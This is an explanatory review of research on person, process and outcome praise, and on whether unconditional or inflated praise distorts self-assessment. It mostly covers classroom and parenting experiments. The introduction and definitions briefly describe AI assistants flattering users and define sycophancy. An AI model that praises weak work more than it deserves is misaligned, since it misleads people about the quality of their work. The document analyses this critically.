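# Process praise, person praise and encouraging AI assistants: does unconditional encouragement distort self-assessment?

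## What do praise, encouragement and accurate self-assessment mean?

Praise is a positive evaluation of someone's work, actions or attributes. Parents, teachers and managers use it to reward and encourage people, and most of them assume that it does good. Psychologists and education researchers have tested that assumption since at least the 1970s, and many have concluded that the effect depends on what the praise is for. Praise for effort or method seems to help learners persist after a failure, while praise for ability can make a failure harder to get over. Researchers have also asked whether praise given regardless of the quality of the work misleads people about how good they are. These questions now also apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which often say something encouraging about people's essays, code and business plans before assessing them.

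Suppose a student writes a weak essay arguing that her school should start an hour later. She cites one figure about teenage sleep, repeats her claim in every paragraph and never mentions the parents who have to be at work by eight. A fair marker would give it 4 out of 10. She shows it to her teacher and to an AI assistant, and either might give any of four replies.

Person praise is praise of a trait or of the whole person, as in "You're a natural writer." Process praise is praise of effort, strategy or way of working, as in "You went looking for a figure to back up your claim, which is a good way to start." Outcome praise, which some studies call product praise, rates the student's work, as in "This is a strong argument." Encouragement supports the student in continuing with the task without judging the draft, as in "Keep at it, you'll get there." *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic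 Motivation* (Henderlong and Lepper, 2002), an influential review of the research, also distinguishes encouragement from praise, describing it as focused on the future and often offered after a poor performance. Encouragement does include a prediction about the student, which, like praise, can be wrong.

Small changes of wording can change the type of praise. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) gives "What a clever approach!" as an example of process praise and "What a smart child!" as an example of person praise. Grammar also matters, since "You are good at math" states a lasting fact about a child, whereas "You did a good job in math" describes one occasion. Some remarks are still hard to classify. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 1,909 sentences into person praise, process praise,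 outcome praise and no praise. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable but suggests that careful readers would classify a fair number of sentences differently.

None of this settles whether a given reply is true. "Strong argument" is false of a 4-out-of-10 essay, but the remark about the figure is correct, since the student did look for evidence. Describing accuracy therefore requires separate terms. Unconditional praise, which psychologists call noncontingent, is praise that someone gives whatever the quality of the work. Inflated praise is stronger than the work deserves, such as "incredibly beautiful" for an ordinary drawing. The two often go together, but unconditional praise is not always inflated. An assistant that tells all thirty students in a class that their arguments are strong will be right about the few who wrote strong ones.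 A reader who knows how good an essay is can spot inflation in a single reply, but has to compare replies to good and bad essays to tell whether praise is unconditional.

### Where praise begins and ends

Henderlong and Lepper adopt the usual definition of praise, which comes from a 1981 work by the psychologist David Kanouse and two colleagues. Praise consists of "positive evaluations made by a person of another's products, performances, or attributes", where the evaluator assumes that the standards behind the evaluation are valid. Those standards matter here because the praiser rarely states them. A student who hears "strong argument" does not know whether that means strong for a seventeen-year-old or strong enough for a newspaper. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that warm praise for adding 5 and 5 may suit a child but would be flattery if given to a mathematics professor.

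By this definition "great question" is praise, although it may sound merely friendly, because it rates the question as better than most. A person who hears it about every question gets the same rating each time. When Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted the Kanouse definition to assistants, they counted the similar phrase "Good observation" as low-intensity praise.

Researchers disagree about whether simply telling someone they are right counts as praise. Henderlong and Lepper treat "That's right" and "You scored 90%" as neutral feedback, which acknowledges a result without praising it. Vennemeyer and colleagues give "That's correct" the lowest score on their scale of praise. The choice affects any count of how often an assistant praises, because confirming a correct sum is praise under one definition and neutral feedback under the other. Henderlong and Lepper's older definition seems better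 for questions about self-assessment, since telling someone that a correct answer is correct is unlikely to mislead them.

Agreement is different from praise. The teacher may agree that school should start later and still find the essay poor, or reject the idea and admire the student's argument for it. Emotional validation accepts a feeling without rating anything the person has done, as in "I understand why you feel that way", an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues. AI researchers often group all three under sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than is warranted. A measure of sycophancy based on agreement can therefore miss an assistant that disagrees politely but overpraises.

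Unconditional praise is most easily confused with unconditional positive regard, a concept from Carl Rogers (1902–1987), the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy. Rogers wanted therapists to care for their clients unconditionally. According to SUNY Cortland's *Rogers Three Characteristics/Attributes Needed for Client-Therapist Relationship*, a teaching summary of his ideas, a therapist may disapprove of some of a client's actions and still accept the client. Rogers extended this attitude to schools. In *Carl Rogers, core conditions and education*, Mark K. Smith (2014) quotes him on "prizing the learner" as an imperfect human being, and on how much students appreciate being understood by a teacher without being evaluated or judged.

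A teacher can have this kind of regard for a student and still give her essay 4 out of 10, because the regard is not a judgment of the essay. Rogers also asked teachers for what he called realness, which meant meeting the student without a front. A teacher who calls a weak argument strong to be kind is putting up a front. Person praise also concerns the whole person, but it is not a form of unconditional regard. "You're a natural writer" is a judgment of the student, and she can reasonably wonder whether it will still hold after her next essay.

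### Attribution, and the conditions under which praise helps

An attribution is what a person takes to be the cause of a success or failure. In schoolwork, people most often mention effort and ability, which differ mainly in how much a person can control them. According to research by the psychologist Bernard Weiner, summarised by Henderlong and Lepper, people who attribute a failure to lack of effort tend to do better afterwards, while those who attribute it to lack of ability tend to do worse. Praise for a success can suggest either cause, and a learner may apply the same reasoning to the next failure. For example, a learner who took success as a sign of being clever may take failure as a sign of not being clever. The psychologist Carol Dweck also distinguished between two beliefs about ability itself. Someone with a fixed mindset believes that people cannot change how intelligent they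 are, while someone with a growth mindset believes that intelligence can develop. A mindset is a lasting belief, whereas an attribution explains a single result. The experiments on praise for effort and praise for intelligence draw on both ideas.

People also infer the causes of their performance from praise that mentions no cause. In a 1986 experiment by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues, pairs of adults took a test that supposedly showed their ability to two "teachers", who were working for the experimenter. Both adults then solved a task and were told their answers were correct, but the teachers praised only one of them. The praised adults typically concluded that they had done badly on the earlier test, and felt worse; those who got no praise concluded that they had done well. The praised adults could reasonably infer that teachers so pleased with a routine success had not expected much of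 them. Young children do not yet reason this way and think the praised pupil is more able. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that the result describes ordinary classrooms, where two pupils working side by side seldom get different feedback for equally good work. The experiment still shows that praise does not always raise self-assessment.

Prompted by results like this one, Henderlong and Lepper identified five conditions that would explain why praise sometimes raised motivation, sometimes lowered it and sometimes did nothing.

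Praise must first seem sincere, because praise that the listener dismisses is unlikely to help. Sweeping praise is the easiest to dismiss. A child told "You're such an angel!" may remember that she stole biscuits that morning. The evidence here is thin, and the two authors call their account of sincerity largely speculative. Praise should also point to causes that the learner can control and leave the learner's sense of autonomy intact. In one study, adults searched for shapes hidden in drawings. Telling them "You did very well on that one" raised their later interest in the task compared with no feedback, but adding "just as you should" removed the gain.

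Praise should make learners feel competent without comparing them with others. Telling people they beat the average raises their motivation at the time, but Corpus and Good report later work in which such praise harmed children's motivation in the longer run, because it taught them to judge success by other people's results. Finally, praise should convey standards that are clear and within reach. A child can learn what good work consists of from "I like the way you are sorting by shape", but if she hears "I've never seen such patient behavior in all my life!", she may dread having to reach that level again.

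Almost all the studies took place in the United States, so their findings may not hold in other cultures. People who infer low ability from praise do so because they see effort as a substitute for ability. In a 1994 study, Chinese students saw effort and ability as going together, and those praised for a success rated themselves highly on both.

These conditions describe when praise motivates. Henderlong and Lepper wanted to explain enjoyment and perseverance, not whether the listener ends up with a true picture of the work. Praise could in principle meet all five conditions and still be wrong, if it were specific, believable and modest in its demands but the essay did not deserve it. In their later review, Corpus and Good partly address this gap by restating the condition about standards as a requirement that praise give specific and accurate information about the quality of the performance.

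### Two ways for a self-assessment to be wrong

A self-assessment is a person's judgement of their own ability or the quality of their work. It can be inaccurate because of bias or poor resolution. Bias is how far self-ratings are above or below measured performance on average. The word "overconfident" describes only positive bias, where people rate their work too highly. Resolution is how well self-ratings distinguish better work from worse, regardless of the average rating.

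Suppose the student writes five essays over a term. The table gives invented marks out of 10 and three sets of ratings she might give herself.

| Essay | Mark | Accurate ratings | Raised ratings | Scrambled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Bias (average rating minus average mark) | | 0 | +2 | 0 |
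| Pairs of essays in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The last row is a simple measure of resolution. Five essays make ten pairs, and the measure is based on whether she gave the better essay in each pair the higher rating. With the scrambled ratings, she gets four pairs right, four wrong and two tied, which is no better than guessing. The correlation between mark and rating, a more common measure, is 1 for the accurate and raised ratings and 0 for the scrambled ones. Only the accurate ratings are calibrated, which means they match measured performance. Praise is also called calibrated when it matches the quality of the work.

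Suppose an assistant tells her "strong argument!" about all five. She may conclude that she writes better than she had thought, and raise her estimate of each score by two points. If the pass mark is 5, she will hand in A and B with confidence and fail both. But she will still know that E is her best, so she will send the right one to an essay competition.

Praise may also distort her self-assessment without changing her average rating. Suppose she had relied on comments to learn which essays worked, and now gets five identical compliments instead. Her ratings would no longer correlate with the marks. She might enter C for the competition and spend a weekend rewriting D, which was her second best. Knowing that the assistant is always nice would not fix this. She could discount every compliment by two points to correct a bias, but she still couldn't tell which essays were better, because the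 compliments were all the same. She would have to rely on her own judgement or on a teacher who marks.

This second error is harder to detect. A researcher who asked her at the start and end of term how good a writer she was would notice the raised ratings but not the scrambled ones. An experiment that reports only average self-ratings can therefore show that praise causes a bias, but not that praise leaves people's judgement of their own work intact.

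### Three questions in one

Whether unconditional encouragement distorts self-assessment is really three questions, and evidence on one of them does not answer the others.

To test whether the type of praise matters, a researcher would hold the essay's quality fixed and compare what the student believes and does after hearing "you're a natural writer" with what she believes and does after "that's a good way to start".

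To test whether it matters that praise is unconditional, a study should keep the words the same and compare a teacher who says "strong argument" only when the argument is strong with one who says it every time. Comparing process praise with person praise would not settle this, because process praise can also be unconditional if it goes to people who made no effort and had no method.

Neither result necessarily carries over to assistants. Most of the classic experiments had an adult praising a child, and the conditions that Henderlong and Lepper drew from them depend on how the listener judges the speaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave one of those conditions, autonomy, out of their measure because, they argue, users do not generally suspect an assistant of praising them for strategic reasons. If that is right, people may be less wary of praise from an assistant than from a flattering colleague.

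## Does praising effort rather than ability help people persist after failure?

Much of the current advice to parents and teachers about praise goes back to experiments in a handful of American primary schools. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, reported that a single sentence of praise after an easy test changed how children of about ten coped with a hard one a few minutes later. Their conclusion that praising intelligence can do harm contradicted a common belief. In a poll they had conducted, 85% of parents said that children need to hear their ability praised to feel smart.

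### One sentence after an easy test

The first of the six experiments involved 128 fifth graders. An experimenter tested each child individually on ten problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the child picks the piece that completes a pattern. After four minutes she marked the answers and said, "Wow, you did very well on these problems." She named a score and added, "That's a really high score." She then told 41 of the children, "You must be smart at these problems," and another 41, "You must have worked hard at these problems." The other 46, the control group, heard nothing more.

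Each child then said what kind of problems they would like to do later. Three of the four options would let the child look good, such as "problems that are pretty easy, so I'll do well". The fourth was problems that the child would learn a lot from without looking so smart. Whatever they chose, the children next got ten problems meant for children two years older, and solved fewer than two on average. The experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse". She asked how much they had enjoyed the problems, whether they would like to take some home, and why they had had trouble. To answer the last question, children turned overlapping discs of coloured paper to divide the blame among lack of effort, lack of ability and lack of time. Finally, they did a third set of problems, as easy as the first.

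| Measure | "You must be smart" | "You must have worked hard" | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems for looking good | 67% | 8% | about half |
| Wanted to take problems home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Blamed lack of ability (out of 36) | 16.5 | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| Blamed lack of effort (out of 36) | 4.9 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Change in score from first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

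Mueller and Dweck's explanation for the pattern is that children attributed their failure to the same cause that the praise had suggested for their success. Those praised for hard work could attribute the low score to a lack of effort and try harder on the next set.

The later experiments tested simpler explanations. When 51 children answered the questions before any failure, the three groups had similar expectations, enjoyed the problems about equally and were equally keen to continue. This counts against the idea that children who hear that they are smart are more disappointed by failure because they expect more of themselves. In another experiment, with 46 children, a second experimenter who did not know what each child had heard told them they had done badly. Most of the differences remained, which suggests that they were not mainly due to fear of letting down the woman who had called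 the children smart. Most also remained when the failure came on a different kind of puzzle, although in that experiment, with 48 children, the groups no longer differed reliably in their wish to continue.

Praise also affected what children wanted to know. After the failure, 88 children chose between reading new strategies for the problems and reading other children's average scores. Of those praised for intelligence, 86% chose the scores, compared with 23% of those praised for effort. The split was much the same in another experiment, in which 51 children chose straight after the first set of problems, when better strategies might still have helped with later ones. In that experiment, the children praised for intelligence also agreed more with the statement that people have a certain amount of intelligence and can't do much to change it.

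The 88 children also wrote about the third set of problems for a child in another state and reported their own score. Of those praised for intelligence, 38% overstated their score, compared with 13% of those praised for effort. Yet when the experimenters asked children how well they had done overall, the groups gave similar answers in every experiment. Praise for intelligence had changed what children concluded about themselves from their performance, and perhaps what they were willing to admit to a stranger, but not how well they thought they had done.

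The experiments measured persistence only by children's desire to take problems home, not by how long they worked on them. Both kinds of praise were also unconditional. The average child solved about two-thirds of the problems they attempted in the first set but was told they had solved at least 80%, and the experimenter told children they must have worked hard without checking whether they had. The experiments therefore cannot show whether accurate praise works differently.

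### What five-year-olds concluded about themselves

Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, asked younger children about themselves more directly. In their experiment on praise, 64 kindergarten children acted out school scenes with a doll that stood for them, while the experimenter played the teacher. In four scenes the doll did well, for instance by finishing a jigsaw puzzle. The teacher then gave one of three kinds of praise:

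- person praise: "You're a good girl", "You're really good at this" or "I'm very proud of you"
- outcome praise: "That's the right way to do it"
- process praise: "You must have tried really hard" or "You found a good way to do it"

The doll then made mistakes in two scenes. In the second, it built a Lego house and forgot the windows, and the teacher said only, "That house has no windows."

Children then said whether the scene made them feel good, nice, smart and good at building the house, which gave a self-assessment score out of 4. While the doll was still succeeding, all three groups averaged at least 3.9. After the mistakes, the average fell to 2.19 with person praise, 3.00 with outcome praise and 3.26 with process praise. The children also rated the house out of 5. Although all three groups were rating the same imaginary house, they gave it 1.97 with person praise, 3.25 with outcome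 praise and 3.48 with process praise. When the experimenter asked what would happen next, some of the children who had heard person praise said things like "I'd be punished". Those who had heard process praise were more likely to put the windows in.

A child who decides from a missing window that she is not smart or not nice has read too much into it. Person praise seems to have made self-assessment less stable, since the children who received it thought as well of themselves as the others did while they were succeeding, but their self-ratings fell further afterward. It is harder to say whether process praise made anyone more accurate, because there was no independent rating of the house, and a child who gave it 3.48 out of 5 may have been too generous. It is also unclear why the older children in Mueller and Dweck's experiments rated their performance similarly whichever praise they received,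 while these younger children did not, possibly because the older ones had just heard a score.

The experiment had no group without praise, so it cannot show whether person praise hurt or process praise helped. But outcome praise ("That's the right way to do it") came out close to process praise on both ratings, even though it doesn't mention effort. Similarly, in a 2007 experiment by Cimpian and colleagues, children who heard "You are a good drawer" were more likely to criticize their own skills and give up after a mistake than children who heard "You did a good job drawing". Researchers usually count the latter as process praise, but it mentions neither effort nor method. These results suggest that avoiding praise of the child's traits may matter more than praising effort.

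### Praise at home

An experiment of this kind takes less than an hour. To see whether praise matters over years, Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues recorded how parents talked to their one- to three-year-olds at home, and later tested the children. Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues summarise the findings, published in 2013 and 2018, in *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*. Children who had heard more process praise as toddlers had a stronger growth mindset by second grade, at seven or eight, and those with a stronger growth mindset did better at school in fourth grade. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also describe a study by Pomerantz and Kempner in which mothers of eight- to twelve-year-olds reported their praise over ten days. Children who heard more person praise had more of a fixed mindset six months later.

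These studies are correlational. Parents who say "you tried hard" may also read more with their children or set them harder puzzles, and those habits could produce the same results. The main outcomes were also beliefs and school performance, so the studies provide little evidence about what a child does in the minutes after a failure. They are still useful because the praise was unscripted and the link was in the direction expected from the experiments.

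### The dispute over replication

Independent researchers first published a close repeat of Mueller and Dweck's experiment more than twenty years later. Li and Bates described three attempts, with 624 Chinese schoolchildren in all, in *Does mindset affect children’s ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, and later published the work as *You can’t change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019).

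Li and Bates's first study gave 190 children the same type of puzzles and the same two sentences of praise as the original, but had no control group. Children praised for effort did better on the final set than children praised for ability, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores spread. Li and Bates estimate that the gap in the original was about 1.3 standard deviations, or 20 points of IQ. The new gap had a p-value of .064 in the draft and .049 in the published version. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the type of praise made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below .05. The new gap is weak evidence because its significance depends on the analysis. The published paper found no effect on eight other measures. According to the draft, children in the two groups were about equally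 likely to choose problems they would learn from, enjoyed the puzzles equally and rated their own performance similarly.

The second and third studies added a group who heard, "Even though we cannot change our basic ability, you work hard at hard problems". If believing that ability is fixed harms performance, this sentence should have lowered the children's scores. In the second study, with 222 children, the type of praise did not affect scores. In the third, with 211, effort praise beat intelligence praise on the easier final puzzles (p = .044), according to the draft, but the children who had heard that ability cannot change did at least as well. The groups did not differ on the harder puzzles. Li and Bates concluded that any benefit came from crediting effort, not from beliefs about ability.

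Carol Dweck and her colleague David Yeager replied the same year. According to *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020), a Progress Focused blog post defending the original experiments, they argued that the second and third studies had too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect. When they pooled the data from all three studies, effort praise had better results. Yeager and Dweck (2020) repeat the point in *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies?* and report the pooled result as p < .05.

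The argument about power is partly right. Li and Bates say that each of their studies had an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The standard formula for comparing two groups puts that chance slightly above even with 95 children in each group, as in the first study, and slightly below even with about 70. Adjusting for children's earlier scores, as Li and Bates did, improves the chance somewhat, but the studies could still easily have missed a small effect. They would almost never miss an effect of 1.3 standard deviations. So pooling the data supports the direction of the original finding, but not its size. Yeager and Dweck acknowledge that they have a stake in the question.

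Yeager and Dweck also questioned whether the Chinese children had really failed. They scored nearly 2.5 standard deviations higher than the American children had, so many of them may not have believed the experimenter who said they had done badly. The objection is fair because the theory concerns reactions to failure. Yeager and Dweck also cite an international survey in which mainland China was one of the few places where a growth mindset was not associated with better test scores, although Li and Bates counter that Mueller and Dweck had found no difference between ethnic groups. If the effect depends this much on culture and on whether children believe they failed, it is narrower than the usual advice to parents suggests.

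Dweck and Yeager also objected that Li and Bates had tested praise but drawn conclusions about mindsets. Researchers disagree too about whether teaching pupils a growth mindset raises their achievement. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, concluded that positive results are rare and possibly spurious, while Yeager and Dweck cite a national American trial in which lower-achieving pupils gained 0.11 standard deviations. But those lessons teach that ability can grow, whereas "You must have worked hard" only explains one success, so resolving that disagreement would not show whether praising effort helps people persist after failure.

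### A failure that the children could see

Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, including Gunderson, avoided unbelievable feedback by giving children a puzzle they really could not finish in time. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their predictions and main analyses before collecting the data so that they could not later pick whichever comparison came out best.

In a study run over Zoom, 150 children aged seven and eight did puzzles that involved fitting shapes together to make simple figures. After each of two easy puzzles, every child heard "You finished the puzzle!" Thirty also heard "You must be good at puzzles", thirty also heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle", and thirty heard nothing more. The other sixty heard comments on how easy the puzzle had been. The experimenter then gave each child a much harder puzzle, in the shape of a camel, and stopped them after two minutes.

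The main comparison, between person and process praise, showed no significant difference. On a persistence scale from 0 to 1, which combined questions such as whether the child wanted another go at the camel, process praise averaged 0.64 and person praise 0.59. Self-evaluation, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 3.78 after process praise, 4.07 after person praise and 4.10 with no praise. These three averages did not differ reliably, but the lowest was for process praise, contrary to the prediction. The self-evaluation measure is also broader than self-assessment as defined earlier, because only one of its three questions asked about skill. The other two asked how much children liked the puzzles and how the puzzles made them feel.

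In an exploratory test, children who received process praise persisted more than children who received no praise, who scored 0.50. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (p = .022). But an experiment with five groups allows many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, and after correction for this the p-value rose to .24. Children who received person praise also persisted more than those who received none, though not significantly. The data are consistent with process praise having a special effect, but also with any friendly remark helping a little.

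This experiment cannot rule out a modest difference either. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, because earlier studies had found gaps that large. Answers to the persistence questions also correlated weakly with one another, so the scale was a noisy measure. Participants may also have blamed a single failed puzzle on bad luck, which is why Kamins and Dweck had used more than one mistake. Still, the experiment did not find an effect as large as the original one, which it should have been able to detect.

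### Is it enough to say nothing?

A teacher can say "you're clever", say "you worked hard", or just hand back the mark. Mueller and Dweck's experiments are less informative about the last option than they look, because even their control children heard "That's a really high score". Skipper and Douglas (2012), in *Is no praise good praise?*, regarded this comment as another kind of praise and used a stricter control group.

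Researchers asked 145 British children aged 9 to 11 to imagine themselves in several school situations. In the first three, they succeeded, with a mark such as 5 out of 5 in maths. One group then read person praise ("You're really good at Maths"), one read process praise ("You worked really hard at this"), and one saw only the mark. In two further situations, all three groups imagined failing, with a mark such as 3 out of 10.

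After the first failure, children in the person-praise group rated their performance lower than the other two groups did, felt worse and were less keen to do another test. The gaps were moderate, between 0.37 and 0.49 standard deviations. The children who had read process praise did not differ significantly from those who had seen only a mark. On a five-point scale, children rated their performance at an average of 2.08 after person praise, 2.65 after process praise and 2.54 after a mark alone. After the second failure, the three groups no longer differed on any measure.

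When 114 university students answered the same three questions, the results were similar, except that praise did not affect how keen they were to continue. Students given person praise rated their own performance 0.75 standard deviations lower than the other two groups did, and again the difference had disappeared by the second failure.

This is some of the clearest evidence that person praise can affect self-assessment in adults as well as children, but it does not show that the praise made their self-assessments less accurate. Everyone had seen the same poor mark, and 2 out of 5 is a reasonable self-rating for a child who got 3 out of 10. The failures were also imaginary, so the answers may partly reflect how people think they ought to feel.

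*Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution* also compares both kinds of praise with none. Children who heard ability praise were more likely to blame a later failure on low ability than children who heard no praise. Effort praise did not change how much children blamed ability, but it made them more likely to say they had not tried hard enough. The praise seems to have led children to explain failure in terms of whatever they had been praised for. An explanation based on effort is easier to act on, but it can also be wrong. A student who worked all weekend on a weak essay may need a better method more than extra hours.

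Mueller and Dweck's results are more mixed when each praised group is compared with the control group rather than with the other praised group. Four of their experiments included a failure. Intelligence praise reduced enjoyment in all four and the wish to continue in three, while effort praise increased enjoyment in two and the wish to continue in only one. But effort praise raised scores on the final set in two experiments, and intelligence praise lowered them in only one. Since the control children had also heard something positive, these comparisons may understate how much effort praise helps beyond a mark alone.

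### Age, and older listeners

The effects of praise can vary with a child's age and sex. In 2007, Corpus (formerly Henderlong) and Lepper gave shape puzzles to preschoolers aged four and five and to children aged nine to eleven. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues report that any praise increased the preschoolers' persistence after failure. Among the older children, process praise had an advantage over person praise only for girls. The preschool result conflicts with that of Cimpian and colleagues, who found that the wording of praise mattered at about the same age. One difference between the studies is that the children in Corpus and Lepper's worked on real puzzles, while those in Cimpian's imagined their drawings.

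Process praise may lead adults to report more interest in a task without changing how they act. In a 2011 study by Haimovitz and Corpus, college students who received process praise reported more interest in the task for its own sake than those who received person praise, but they were no more likely to take extra puzzles home or ask for their marked puzzles. Similarly, person praise changed how Skipper and Douglas's students felt and rated themselves, but not their wish to continue.

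Effort praise may even backfire with teenagers. Amemiya and Wang argued in 2018 that adolescents tend to hear praise for effort as a sign that the adult thinks they have little ability. A sixteen-year-old who is told "you worked hard" may notice that nobody said the work was good. Adults in Meyer's 1986 experiment drew much the same inference from praise for an easy success, but young children did not.

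Applying the classic findings to older people is risky. Mueller and Dweck's participants were between 9 and 12, and Kamins and Dweck's were 5 or 6. There is little evidence on adults, and it concerns feelings and self-ratings more than behaviour.

### Praise that names no cause

A lot of everyday praise, such as "yeah", "Awesome!" or a thumbs up, approves of a result without linking it to ability, effort or any other cause, so the listener has to work out what earned it. *High fives motivate*, Morris and Zentall's study of 95 children aged five and six, calls this ambiguous praise. As the title indicates, praise can motivate children without naming effort.

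Mueller and Dweck's control group offers indirect evidence on the same point, because "That's a really high score" names no cause either. These children's results usually fell between those of the other two groups. In the first experiment, about half chose problems that would make them look good and half chose problems they would learn from. They blamed their failure on lack of ability more than the effort group did, but less than the intelligence group did. Listeners may fill the gap with whatever explanation they already favour. A child who thinks she is clever may hear "Awesome!" as confirmation, while another may hear it as credit for an hour's work. If so, ambiguous praise would do little to change how people explain their results, and its effects would vary between listeners.

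People rarely hear just one kind of praise. Zentall and Morris varied the mix of praise given to five- and six-year-olds and found that the children persisted more when a larger share of it was about process. A single "you're so clever" among many remarks about method may therefore matter less than it does in experiments that give only one sentence of praise.

### Which claim has more support?

The advice to praise effort rather than ability combines the claim that praising ability does harm with the claim that praising effort does good. An experiment that compares only these two kinds of praise cannot separate the two effects.

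| Study | Age | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Dweck | 9–12 | Intelligence, effort, or "a really high score" alone | After failure, intelligence praise lowered enjoyment; effort praise beat the control group on some measures |
| Kamins and Dweck | 5–6 | Person, outcome or process praise | After mistakes, self-assessment fell furthest with person praise |
| Gunderson and colleagues | 1–3, followed into school | More or less process praise at home | More process praise went with a stronger growth mindset; correlational |
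| Corpus and Lepper | 4–5 | Person, process or no praise | Any praise helped |
| Corpus and Lepper | 9–11 | Person, process or no praise | Process praise had an advantage for girls only |
| Haimovitz and Corpus | College students | Person or process praise | More reported motivation with process praise; same behaviour |
| Skipper and Douglas | 9–11 | Person praise, process praise or a mark alone | Person praise worst after one failure; process praise no better than a mark |
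| Skipper and Douglas | University students | Person praise, process praise or a mark alone | Same for feelings and self-ratings; no effect on wish to continue |
| Li and Bates | 9–13 | Intelligence or effort praise | At most a small advantage for effort praise |
| Bennett-Pierre and colleagues | 7–8 | Person praise, process praise or "You finished the puzzle!" | No difference between the types; process praise beat none in an exploratory test only |

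The evidence that person praise does harm is stronger than the evidence that process praise helps. Person praise led to worse reactions than a mark alone in both of Skipper and Douglas's samples, and to worse reactions than a bare "high score" in most of Mueller and Dweck's comparisons of enjoyment and the wish to continue. The evidence that process praise is better than neutral feedback is less consistent, and Skipper and Douglas found no statistically significant advantage. The harm from person praise is not certain either. When children in Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' study failed at real puzzles, those who had heard "You must be good at puzzles" did no worse than those who had heard no praise.

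The newer studies also suggest that any effect is much smaller than the one from 1998, and Skipper and Douglas could no longer detect it after a second failure. The evidence gives teachers a modest reason to avoid telling a student who has written a good essay "you're a natural writer", but less reason to think that "you worked hard" will help the student more than an honest mark.

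## Does unconditional or inflated praise from people distort self-assessment?

The claim that praise can mislead people about how good they are rests on different studies from the claim about effort and ability praise. The evidence for it is thinner than the usual warnings about overpraised children suggest. Two lines of research compare people's self-ratings with their measured performance, but neither was designed to test the effects of praise. Researchers who varied praise, or recorded it in homes and classrooms, mostly measured other outcomes, such as self-esteem, willingness to take on a challenge, or exam grades.

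Much of this work grew out of a dispute over the self-esteem movement, which began in the United States in the 1970s. Self-esteem is a person's opinion of their overall worth, not of a particular ability or piece of work. Pupils with higher self-esteem tended to get better grades, and many schools concluded that raising self-esteem would raise grades. Their lessons included exercises in which pupils praised themselves and one another. Self-esteem scores rose, but scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, fell over the same period. *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students* (Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that the median male college student of about 1995 had higher self-esteem scores than 86% of his peers in 1968, although students may only have become more willing to rate themselves highly. In 2003 the psychologist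 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that good performance probably raises self-esteem rather than the other way round. They found that efforts to boost self-esteem had not improved schoolwork and had sometimes been counterproductive. Newswise's *Feeling pretty good about yourself?*, a press release on the review, quotes their advice to use self-esteem "as a reward rather than an entitlement", which amounts to advice against unconditional praise. But the review was about whether self-esteem improves people's lives, not whether praise makes them misjudge their work.

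### Overconfidence and the easy questions

*Understanding Overconfidence* (Ehrlinger, Mitchum and Dweck, 2016) provides the closest link between mindsets and accurate self-assessment. In the first study, people with a fixed mindset were more overconfident about their performance than people with a growth mindset. In the second, the researchers taught participants one view or the other. Those who learned that intelligence is fixed paid less attention to the difficult problems and were more overconfident, and the difference in attention helped explain the difference in confidence. In the third, the researchers directed people's attention to the difficult parts of the task, and those with a fixed mindset were then no more overconfident than the rest.

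Suppose a test has six easy questions and four hard ones, and a student gets only the easy ones right. If she spends longer on the easy ones, she will mostly remember questions that went well, and she may guess that she scored 9 when she scored 6. Ehrlinger and her colleagues measured this kind of error, called bias, but did not report resolution.

None of this involved praise. But in one of Mueller and Dweck's experiments, children praised for intelligence agreed more strongly that intelligence is fixed. Together, the findings suggest that person praise could encourage a fixed view of ability, which would draw attention away from hard problems and so produce overconfidence. However, the evidence for these two steps comes from separate experiments with different people. The evidence that praise encourages a fixed view is the weaker of the two, because Li and Bates found little when they repeated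 the original work. The argument also concerns the type of praise rather than its accuracy, since a clever child could come to see ability as fixed after being told she is clever.

Attention might still matter for unconditional praise. A teacher who admires the one good figure in a weak essay without mentioning the missing counterargument is directing the student's attention to the part that went well. If attention to the easy parts makes people overconfident, that comment could mislead the student even though it is true. None of these studies tested such comments, but the third suggests drawing attention to the hard part as a remedy.

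Ehrlinger's results don't show whether overrating one's own performance does any harm. In *Emotional Costs of Inaccurate Self-Assessments*, Kim and Chiu (2011) compared how well students thought they had done with how well they had actually done. Students who rated themselves too high or too low reported more dejection than those who were about right. In his doctoral thesis, *Know Thyself*, Kim (2010) had already argued that errors in both directions also undermine motivation and later performance. This research measures bias directly, but it mainly concerns the consequences of misjudging oneself rather than the causes, which could include flattery from parents, generous marking at school or never having seen a better essay.

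### Children who think their parents overpraise them

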